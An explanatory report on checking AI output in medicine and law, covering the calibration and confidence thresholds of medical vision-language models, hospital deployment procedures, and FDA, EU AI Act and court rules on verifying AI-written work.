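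Reviewers' confidence is also a poor measure of whether they have caught an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent that sometimes produced faulty programs without any visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these faults were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

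A checklist can direct reviewers' attention to the most likely gaps. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI-written notes most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and reported symptoms. A doctor could check the note for each of these before signing, instead of rereading it and hoping to notice what is missing. Software can help check claims that have a source, as the citation checkers tested on legal briefs do.

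The more work a reviewer has to redo, the less time AI can save. Suppose an AI draft saves a lawyer 60 minutes. Opening the ten cases it cites takes 20 minutes, which leaves a saving of 40. Searching independently for missing authorities takes another 50 minutes, which makes the work 10 minutes slower than it would be without AI. The lawyer can skip that search and keep the 40 minutes, but will then catch almost no omissions.

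## How should a deployer decide how far to rely on a vision-language model?

A deployer should measure the model's error rate on its own cases for each task, and let the model answer only where that rate is low enough for the harm at stake. The model's confidence can help decide which cases to pass to a person, but medical VLMs are usually much more confident than accurate, so the deployer should test that confidence too. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026), a site with about 1,000 labelled questions of its own could show for some models that fewer than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong, but could not show for any model that fewer than 5% were.

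### The model's confidence and the user's trust

"Calibration" can describe a model or its user. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Williams uses a definition from research on automation, in which a user is well calibrated if their trust in a tool matches what the tool can do.

A model's confidence figures can be accurate even when a doctor misjudges how far to rely on it, and the reverse is also true. An accurate confidence figure of 60% doesn't help if the doctor accepts every answer. A doctor who knows which findings a model tends to miss can work fairly safely with it, even if its confidence figures are meaningless.

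Williams points out that a deployer can check whether people rely on a tool appropriately by measuring how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. By that standard, the doctors in the Spanish copilot trial were poorly calibrated, since a visible suggestion swayed them about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Trust also has to be specific to the task, because a model that measures a nodule well may be poor at detecting one.

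### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of a model's calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions:

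| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence (%) | Right (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90–100% | 600 | 95 | 75 | 20 |
| 70–89% | 300 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 50–69% | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.15$, so stated confidence differs from accuracy by 15 percentage points on average.

A model can also get a low ECE by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help anyone pick out the doubtful ones. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this problem. SteerConf, a method that prompts the model in several ways and combines the results, gave the small medical model MedGemma an ECE of only 0.05 on an easy set of questions. But its AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than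 a wrong one, was a modest 0.69.

SteerConf had moved most confidence scores close to the average accuracy on the easy set. On two harder sets, where MedGemma was right 46% and 24% of the time, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.30 and 0.49. A hospital that relied on the published ECE for the easy set could badly misjudge how reliable the scores are for its own cases.

### How well do medical VLMs know when they are wrong?

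*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on questions about medical images, measuring confidence by how often 20 sampled answers agreed. Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-32B was right 65.1% of the time with an average confidence of 95.4%. Larger models were usually more accurate but no better calibrated, and no prompting style helped consistently.

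The confidence a model states in words is often less reliable. In *HalluCXR*, Qwen2-VL gave 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those contained a hallucination. In *Confident but Unreliable* (2026), a test on brain MRI scans, the most accurate model also had the highest average stated confidence on its wrong answers, at 96.8%. A more accurate model may therefore make fewer errors, but they may be harder to spot.

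A model's stated confidence carries some information. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), diagnoses given with higher confidence were more likely to match those of at least one of three dermatologists. But even at top confidence, Gemini 3 Flash Preview matched only 67% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 47%.

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement across 20 answers on 94 multiple-choice cases. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

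| Model | First stated confidence | Agreement | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

With so few cases, each figure could be off by about 0.1. Still, Gemini's stated confidence was nearly useless, while the agreement among its repeated answers was informative. For Claude, asking once seemed to work about as well as asking 20 times. These models are no longer current, and a deployer can't assume that a newer one will resemble any of them.

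Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, gives similarly mixed results. Liao and colleagues found that, for LLaVA-Med, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.73 on VQA-RAD but only 0.56 on a much larger set of chest X-ray questions. Comparing the answers with those for a distorted image raised the figures to 0.74 and 0.58.

In one set of chest X-ray reports, semantic entropy scored 0.57 to 0.60 across three models at separating wrong claims from right ones, and the distorted-image method scored 0.59 to 0.63. A score of 0.6 means that a wrong claim is rated more doubtful than a right one only six times in ten, so neither method is reliable enough for choosing which sentences a radiologist can skip.

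Other combinations work much better. On endoscopy images, Gautam and colleagues obtained a best AUROC of 0.89 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.74 for MedGemma. The same detector can therefore work well for one model and set of images and poorly for another.

Calibrating a model's confidence scores is easier than improving how they rank right answers against wrong ones. Platt scaling uses labelled cases to fit a curve that converts a model's confidence into the accuracy observed at that level. Byun and colleagues found that it cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.42 to 0.04 on open questions for the mid-sized models. Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't move a wrong answer below a right one. Adding the distorted-image signal as a second input did change the order, and raised the AUROC by 5.3 points on average. Between 100 and 200 labelled examples gave nearly all of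 the benefit, so a hospital has little reason to use uncorrected confidence scores.

HalluCXR suggests a warning sign that takes even less computation, response length, which predicted hallucination with an AUROC of up to 0.91. Some of that probably reflects the type of question, since requests for a differential diagnosis produced long responses that nearly always contained an error, while yes/no questions produced short ones that usually didn't. Length may be much less useful to a hospital that asks only one type of question.

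### When should the system answer?

The penalty that OpenAI proposed for test questions also gives a rule for deployment. If a correct answer gains 1 point, an error costs $c$ points and abstaining scores 0, a model that is right with probability $p$ gains $p - c(1-p)$ on average by answering. This is positive only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the system should answer when its confidence is above 50%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%, and at 99 times it is 99%. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often trace rules of this kind to a 1970 paper by Chow.

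Abstaining usually has drawbacks too, such as taking up a radiologist's time or making the patient wait. If these carry a penalty of $a$, the threshold drops to $(c-a)/(1+c)$. With $c = 9$ and $a = 0.5$, the threshold is 85% instead of 90%.

The rule works only if $p$ is the real chance of being right. A hospital with $c = 9$ that trusted the model's stated confidence in the ECE table would accept the 600 answers in the top row, because their stated confidence is at least 90%. Only 75% of them are right, so each is worth $0.75 - 9 \times 0.25 = -1.5$ points on average, and the hospital would do better never to use the model.

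### Choosing a threshold with 1,000 local X-rays

A hospital can measure how a VLM performs at each confidence threshold instead of relying on the confidence figures themselves. Suppose it wants to use a VLM to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Its radiologists label 1,000 recent X-rays, one per patient, and the hospital tests five thresholds that it chose beforehand.

| Minimum confidence | Answered | Wrong | Coverage (%) | Error among answered (%) | Upper limit on error (%) |
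| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 150 | 100 | 15.0 | 17.8 |
| 80% | 700 | 56 | 70 | 8.0 | 10.7 |
| 90% | 500 | 20 | 50 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| 95% | 300 | 6 | 30 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 6.5 |

A risk-coverage curve plots the error among answered cases against coverage, the share of cases the model answers. The error falls quickly as coverage shrinks if the confidence score is good, and stays flat if the score is useless.

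Suppose the hospital will tolerate an error rate of 5% among answered cases. At the 90% threshold, the system answers half the X-rays with an observed error rate of 4.0%, but 20 errors in 500 answers could occur by chance even if the true rate were 6.5%. The limits in the last column account for chance and for the hospital's choice among five thresholds. The probability that all five limits hold at once is at least 95%.

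Only the 95% threshold passes. The 99% threshold has the lowest observed error but fails because 100 answers are too little evidence. Of the next 1,000 X-rays, the hospital can expect the model to answer about 300 and get about six wrong, while radiologists read the other 700.

This procedure, called Learn-then-Test, is closely related to conformal prediction. Both use a labelled calibration set to give a statistical guarantee without assuming anything about how the model works. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose thresholds by observed error alone, the real error exceeded their 20% tolerance in 409 of 778 tests, compared with one of 210 when they included the safety margin.

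Conformal risk control limits the average of a chosen loss instead. If the loss is the share of all X-rays that the model answers wrongly, the hospital takes the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $k$ is the number of wrong answers at that threshold, $n$ is the number of calibration cases and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. With $\alpha = 2.5\%$, the 90% threshold passes, since 21/1,001 is 2.1%. This is a weaker promise. It counts all 500 abstentions as harmless and holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the error among answered cases could still be well above 2.5%.

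The hospital in this example has an unusually good model. With 1,000 questions from SLAKE and a 20% tolerance, Khanmohammadi and colleagues could accept 70.0% of answers from InternVL3.5-14B and none from LLaVA-NeXT. At a 10% tolerance, they could accept only 26.9% of the best model's answers. They used half of the labels to train a small program that estimates confidence from the model's internal states, and the other half to set the threshold for accepting an answer.

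Splitting the labels can greatly reduce coverage when there are few of them. With 500 labels for Qwen3-VL-8B, using them all to set the threshold gave 48.7% coverage, compared with 5.1% after a split. The labels also have to come from enough different patients. SLAKE has about 12 questions per image, and several of the guarantees no longer held when the researchers counted images instead of questions. Ten questions about each of 100 patients provide much less evidence than one question about each of 1,000.

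Narrower systems face the same trade-off. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of retinal screening, one glaucoma detection method could answer 60.8% of cases with a 5% error rate, but its error rate rose to 10.8% when it answered 90% of cases.

A system that writes reports can delete each claim that falls below a threshold, as *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) describes. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite a test on whether objects were present, in which keeping hallucinations below 5% meant abstaining on more than 80% of claims. Deleting a doubtful but true finding creates an omission, so the report should show where claims were deleted.

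### When the patients or scanners change

All these guarantees assume that new cases and calibration cases can be treated as random draws from the same pool. Suppose that above the 95% threshold the model is wrong on 1% of standard X-rays and 11% of X-rays from portable machines. If portable machines produce a tenth of the answered cases, the overall error is 2%. If the hospital opens a new intensive care unit and that share rises to half, the error rises to 6% with the same model and threshold.

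Khanmohammadi and colleagues say a site has to label new cases and certify again after a change of scanner, case mix or question style. The guarantee is also an average, so it doesn't protect every group of patients even when nothing changes. In this example, the hospital's original 2% average already included an 11% error rate on portable X-rays.

A guarantee also covers only the kind of error the deployer chose to count. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that give a radiologist several AI-written reports, with a guarantee that at least one is probably acceptable. Earlier systems often judged acceptability with CheXbert, software that extracts findings from a report and compares them with those in the original radiologist's report. Radiologists rated 970 AI-written reports against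 the images, and their ratings were not positively associated with the CheXbert scores.

Part of the problem was the original reports used as the standard of comparison, because the radiologists also found 30 of those 97 unacceptable. One method met its guaranteed 70% target, but only by returning nearly all of the ten candidate reports for each patient, so a radiologist would still have had to work out which one to use.

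### What 300 cases without an error prove

If a model makes no errors in $n$ independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives the rule of three:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred cases without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 1%. The hospital needs 3,000 error-free cases to show that the rate is below 0.1%. A single error in 300 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

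Only relevant cases count toward $n$. HalluCXR's 856 X-rays include 18 with a confirmed fracture, so a model that found all 18 could still be missing about 15% of fractures. For rare and dangerous findings, a hospital would have to collect known cases from past years, because a sample of recent X-rays won't contain enough.

### A procedure for a hospital

The same approach should work for other deployers if they replace the X-rays with their own cases. The right-hand column gives an assessment of how well research supports each step.

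| Step | What it rests on |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Define the task and the tolerable harm | Judgement |
| 2. Test on local data | Strong evidence that results differ between settings |
| 3. Try blank and swapped images | Good evidence of the problem, but the pass mark is a judgement |
| 4. Count omissions as well as inventions | Strong evidence |
| 5. Test with mitigation on and off | Strong evidence that the effect varies by model |
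| 6. Pilot silently | Mostly judgement |
| 7. Set the level of review by severity | Judgement, with some evidence from reviewer experiments |
| 8. Monitor after each update | Sound statistics, but the schedule is a judgement |

A narrow task is easier to test. In HalluCXR, asking generative models a yes/no question about a named finding, rather than asking for a full description, cut the hallucination rate by 55 percentage points on average. This comparison overstates the advantage of narrow questions, because a short answer has less room for mistakes and can't reveal findings that nobody asked about. Two of the models also tended to answer "yes" whether or not the finding was present, and did little better than chance when "yes" and "no" cases counted equally. Clinicians, and ideally patients, should decide the tolerable harm, which sets $c$, because no experiment can determine how many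 unnecessary scans are as bad as one missed cancer.

The local test should use consecutive cases, including normal ones. In HalluCXR, Gemini 3 Flash hallucinated on 89% of normal X-rays and about two-thirds of abnormal ones, so testing it only on abnormal cases would have understated its overall hallucination rate. Radiologists should label the images afresh, because raters in Kontogeorgis and colleagues' study rejected many of the original reports.

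In the blank-image check, the hospital repeats the test with a black image and measures how much accuracy drops. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept most of their benchmark accuracy without images, but the open models that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested lost 61% of their correct answers. The two studies used different models and questions, so neither result predicts what a hospital will find.

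In the swapped-image check, the hospital pairs each question with another patient's X-ray that shows the opposite finding, and counts how often the answer stays the same. This check is harder to pass by accident than one with a black image, because a model may detect a black image and decline to answer, but a swapped X-ray looks normal. If 60 of 200 answers stay the same, the model either did not use the image in those 60 cases or misread one X-ray in each pair.

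Confidence can't replace these checks. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested whether confidence was lower for answers that stayed the same when they swapped in unrelated pictures. Of their nine confidence measures, only one, the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, was significantly lower. In one condition of *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, a test on breast tissue slides, models reported an average confidence of 67.6 out of 100 but got only about half the answers right. Their confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

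A deployer should count omissions and inventions separately, because mitigation can reduce one while increasing the other. In HalluCXR, combining six models cut inventions by up to 84.8% but increased omissions. A hospital should run the same cases with mitigation on and off and check which answers change. Suppose mitigation corrects 60 errors in 1,000 cases and introduces 40 new ones. The net gain of 20 is barely larger than chance could produce, and if the new errors include missed collapsed lungs, the hospital should leave the method off. It also has to choose the confidence threshold again for each setting, because mitigation can change the model's confidence scores.

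In a silent pilot, the model runs on live cases, but nobody treating the patients sees its answers. This can reveal problems that a stored test set won't contain, such as failed uploads, images attached to the wrong patient, and a different mix of cases at night. A second radiologist should review the cases where the model and the original report disagree, plus a random sample of those where they agree, since both can be wrong. If the model answers 30% of X-rays, it takes 1,000 X-rays to get 300 answers. A busy department could collect that many in a week or two, but a week is too short to cover rare findings.

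The level of review should depend on how much harm an error could cause. For a low-risk question, such as which view an X-ray shows, an occasional spot check may be enough. For a collapsed lung, $c$ might be 99, and the hospital would need 300 relevant cases without an error to show that the error rate is probably below 1%. Few hospitals will have that many, so a radiologist should read the image first and then compare that reading with the model's output. For risks between these extremes, a radiologist could check the findings in the model's report and search independently for dangerous ones it might have missed.

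Staff also need to know what the tests found for each task. A note such as "Reliable for fluid around the lungs on standard X-rays, untested on portables" helps them decide when to trust the model much more than a single accuracy figure does. A few months later, the hospital can measure the two rates that Williams describes and see whether staff rely on the model where they should.

The hospital should repeat the whole local test after any update to the model, the prompt or the mitigation method, because the threshold was set for the old system. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates in advance. Between updates, the hospital can watch for other changes by tracking the share of cases that the model answers, which requires no labels. A jump from 30% to 45% in a month, for example, would be a warning sign.

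A monthly check of 100 randomly chosen answers adds direct evidence about errors. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever it finds five or more errors. If the true error rate is still 2%, this causes a false alarm in about 5% of months. If the rate has risen to 6%, the check has a 72% chance of catching the rise in the first month. A hospital that can't accept a 28% chance of missing it that month needs to check more answers.

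## What do regulators, courts and professional bodies require?

Most of the medical rules discussed here put duties on the companies that supply AI, while those for legal work put them almost entirely on the lawyers and litigants who use it. Nearly all the rules rely on a person to check the output, but none sets a minimum share of errors that the person must catch. The EU's main rule on human oversight won't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

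### When does decision software count as a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but the four criteria come from the statute, and software has to meet all of them:

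1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment and doesn't replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

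A vision-language model intended to read X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is a device even if a radiologist carefully checks its output. Software that analyzes a phone photo of a mole for a medical purpose is a device for the same reason. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, because it fails the third criterion.

In one of its examples, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a recommended diagnosis for a professional to finalize. If the software also analyzes the image to produce the findings, the agency does intend to oversee it as a device. The summary software can still do harm by dropping a finding or reversing a negative finding, as AI-written clinical notes sometimes do, and the radiologist may be the only check on it.

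The criteria depend on the software's intended use, so it is somewhat unclear how they apply to general-purpose assistants. A doctor can show one an X-ray even if the vendor never offered the assistant for that use.

### What a clinician needs to see

The FDA recommends that vendors meet the fourth criterion by stating the intended users and patients, listing the information the software needs, and describing in plain language how they developed and tested it. The output should also show anything relevant to the particular patient, such as missing or corrupted data.

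In one of the guidance's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails this test. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the doctor can't see which parts of the patient's record it used, how varied the training cases were, or what drove the recommendation. The program is therefore a device, even though it doesn't analyze images.

The FDA also says automation bias grows when users have little time to consider other information, so software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion. An alarm for sepsis or stroke, for example, therefore counts as a device.

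The guidance draws the line in a sensible place, but it is too optimistic about decisions that aren't urgent. In the first Pakistani trial, flawed recommendations lowered the scores of trained physicians working on written cases, not emergencies. From a description of how a vendor tested a model, a doctor can learn how often it is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient. The patient-specific information should help more. If the software reports that it found no kidney test in the record, the doctor can look for one. But if it overlooks a diagnosis entirely, the doctor has no recommendation whose basis they could review.

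The guidance places no requirements on clinicians. A vendor can meet the fourth criterion by making review possible, even if a hospital doesn't give its doctors time to do it.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA's 2026 guidance replaced a 2022 version. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the change allows more products onto the market without FDA review. For instance, the agency now says it won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Doctors' review will therefore be the main safeguard for more products.

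### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
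- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act therefore requires more of both providers and deployers than the FDA guidance does. But it doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch a particular share of errors, and overseers who are aware of automation bias can still be influenced by it.

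Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. With some exceptions, a deployer can't act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it, but there is no equivalent requirement for a diagnosis.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them:

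| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III | Emergency patient triage, legal research for judges | December 2, 2027 |
| Products covered by EU safety laws in Annex I | Medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Research tools for law firms aren't on the Annex III list. Cars fall under separate vehicle laws, and the Act's oversight requirements will apply to them only through future rules made under those laws.

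The duties also don't cover systems already on the market when the duties start, unless the design later changes significantly. A hospital could buy an X-ray reader in June 2028 and use it for years without Article 14 ever applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

The new regulation also weakened a duty already in force. Suppliers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The rules for medical AI may change again before 2028, because the European Commission (2025) has proposed revising both medical device law and the AI Act's list of product laws.

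### Checking citations before filing

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, is advisory, but it applies professional rules that most states have adopted in some form. It says that lawyers must understand the limits of the AI tools they use and can't leave professional judgment to those tools. How carefully lawyers need to check the output depends on the tool and the task.

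In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts may not have to read every contract if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. This is the only rule here that bases the amount of checking on measured accuracy, but a small test doesn't prove much. A lawyer who finds no errors in 50 summaries could still have a tool that gets almost 6% wrong.

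The opinion also suggests that tools designed for legal work may need less checking, especially if the lawyer has had good experience with them. That advice looks risky given *Farris* and the hallucination rates that Magesh and colleagues found in such tools.

Florida has since adopted a firmer rule for court filings. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on June 15, and penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

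The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026) would go further by having signers vouch that they have verified the whole filing, including that its citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated". The court expected the rule to take effect on October 1, but its *Rules Advisories* page showed only preliminary approval in early September, and Demir still described the rule as a proposal in October.

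California's State Bar has narrowed its proposed duty for lawyers to verify AI output. Its first draft would have required them to verify "any output" they used in representing a client, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). After public comments, the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) kept a general duty of professional judgment but would require lawyers to verify only that cited authorities are not fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. The narrower duty is more realistic, since verifying every output could mean redoing all the work. Demir reports that California had not adopted the proposal by October.

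The table compares these three rules with the errors found in real filings. The Florida entries depend partly on interpretation, because "accurately cited" could mean only that the reference is correct.

| Error | Florida | Texas (proposed) | California (proposed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The case doesn't exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The quotation is false | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| The case doesn't support the claim | Unclear | Only if the holding is fabricated | Yes |
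| A controlling case is missing | No | No | No |

Texas says its rule isn't meant to settle disputes about how to interpret a real case. That protects honest argument, but some AI misreadings will look like it. Lawyers already have to tell a court about controlling decisions that go against their client, but the usual rule covers only decisions they know about. A lawyer who relied on an AI answer that omitted such a decision might never have seen it, although failing to look for it could still breach the general duty of competence.

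The Florida and Texas rules both limit some of the signer's promises to what the signer knows or believes, but not the promise about citations. A lawyer who checks 20 citations and misses one false quotation has therefore made an inaccurate statement to the court, even if a careful reader would have missed it too. The judge then decides whether to impose a penalty. In Texas, the judge would have to presume good faith and, before dismissing a case, either try lesser penalties or explain why they wouldn't be enough.

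Other courts have written rules specifically about AI. In June, Connecticut's judges began requiring filers to verify citations and evidence that AI produced, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026) reports that in November a federal appeals court required human review of all filings that use AI.

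Florida's Supreme Court, by contrast, barred local courts from requiring people to disclose AI use, because those courts' differing orders had created a "patchwork". A rule that covers every filing is easier to apply than one that covers only filings made with AI, since a lawyer may not know that a colleague or a search tool used it.

### What sanctions depend on

Judges seem to care most about how much work the error caused and how the lawyer behaves once someone has found it. In December 2025, an Oregon court fined a lawyer $15,500 for citing fake cases and not being "adequately forthcoming, candid, or apologetic", according to Bloomberg Government. Earlier that year, a New York judge put the usual range of fines at $1,500 to $5,000. The largest sums compensate opponents for their time. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their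 fake citations.

Accepting responsibility can help a lawyer avoid a fine. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility for its errors. Other penalties include referral to the bar and, as in *Farris*, removal from the case and loss of payment.

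Higher fines could lead more lawyers to check their briefs. Suppose a fifth of a lawyer's unchecked briefs contain a fabricated case and courts catch one in ten of those. With a $5,000 fine, skipping the check costs $100 per brief on average, about the same as 20 minutes of work at $300 an hour. With a $15,500 fine, it costs $310. Harm to the client and to the lawyer's reputation would add to both figures. But fines give lawyers much less reason to look for a subtle misreading or a missing case, because courts are less likely to spot those errors.

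### Should the user or the supplier be responsible?

Professionals already have a duty to check their work, and Workplace Privacy Report's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) points out that the duty to verify legal authorities is older than AI. A lawyer chooses the tool, knows the client's facts, and can open a cited case in a couple of minutes. Courts can discipline the lawyer directly, whereas the vendor is usually not a party to the case. If lawyer and vendor shared responsibility, each might leave the checking to the other.

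These arguments are convincing for errors that someone can catch by looking up a source. They are weaker for omissions, because finding one may take as long as redoing the research. They are also weaker for people without lawyers, who may not be able to afford a database that shows whether a case is still good law.

Suppliers know much more than doctors do about how often their systems fail. If an assistant makes a dangerous error in one answer in 1,000, a doctor who asks 500 questions a year has a 61% chance of encountering none. A supplier that handles a million questions has about 1,000 such errors to study and can correct the system for every customer at once. It also decides which mitigation methods to build in and how to advertise the result.

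A user's check can fail if the reference database itself contains fabricated material. The judge in *Mata* attached one of ChatGPT's invented cases to his 2023 opinion as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both then added the full text of the fake case, with links to other fake cases, but removed it within days. Both now put warnings on opinions that discuss fabricated citations.

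Making suppliers pay for every error would have drawbacks. They can't control what a doctor leaves out of a question, and they might raise prices or have their systems refuse useful requests. Users might also check answers less if someone else bore the cost of errors.

Responsibility should therefore depend on who can realistically find the error. Users should answer for errors they could have found by opening a source, and suppliers for those that only large-scale testing can reveal. This means suppliers should publish error and omission rates for each task, give notice of updates, and be liable for misleading claims about accuracy.

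The AI Act will require some of this, since suppliers of high-risk systems will have to state each system's accuracy in its instructions. The court and bar rules described here require none of it from companies that sell legal AI.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient injured by defective diagnostic software could therefore claim compensation from its maker. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a client who lost money because of a false citation.
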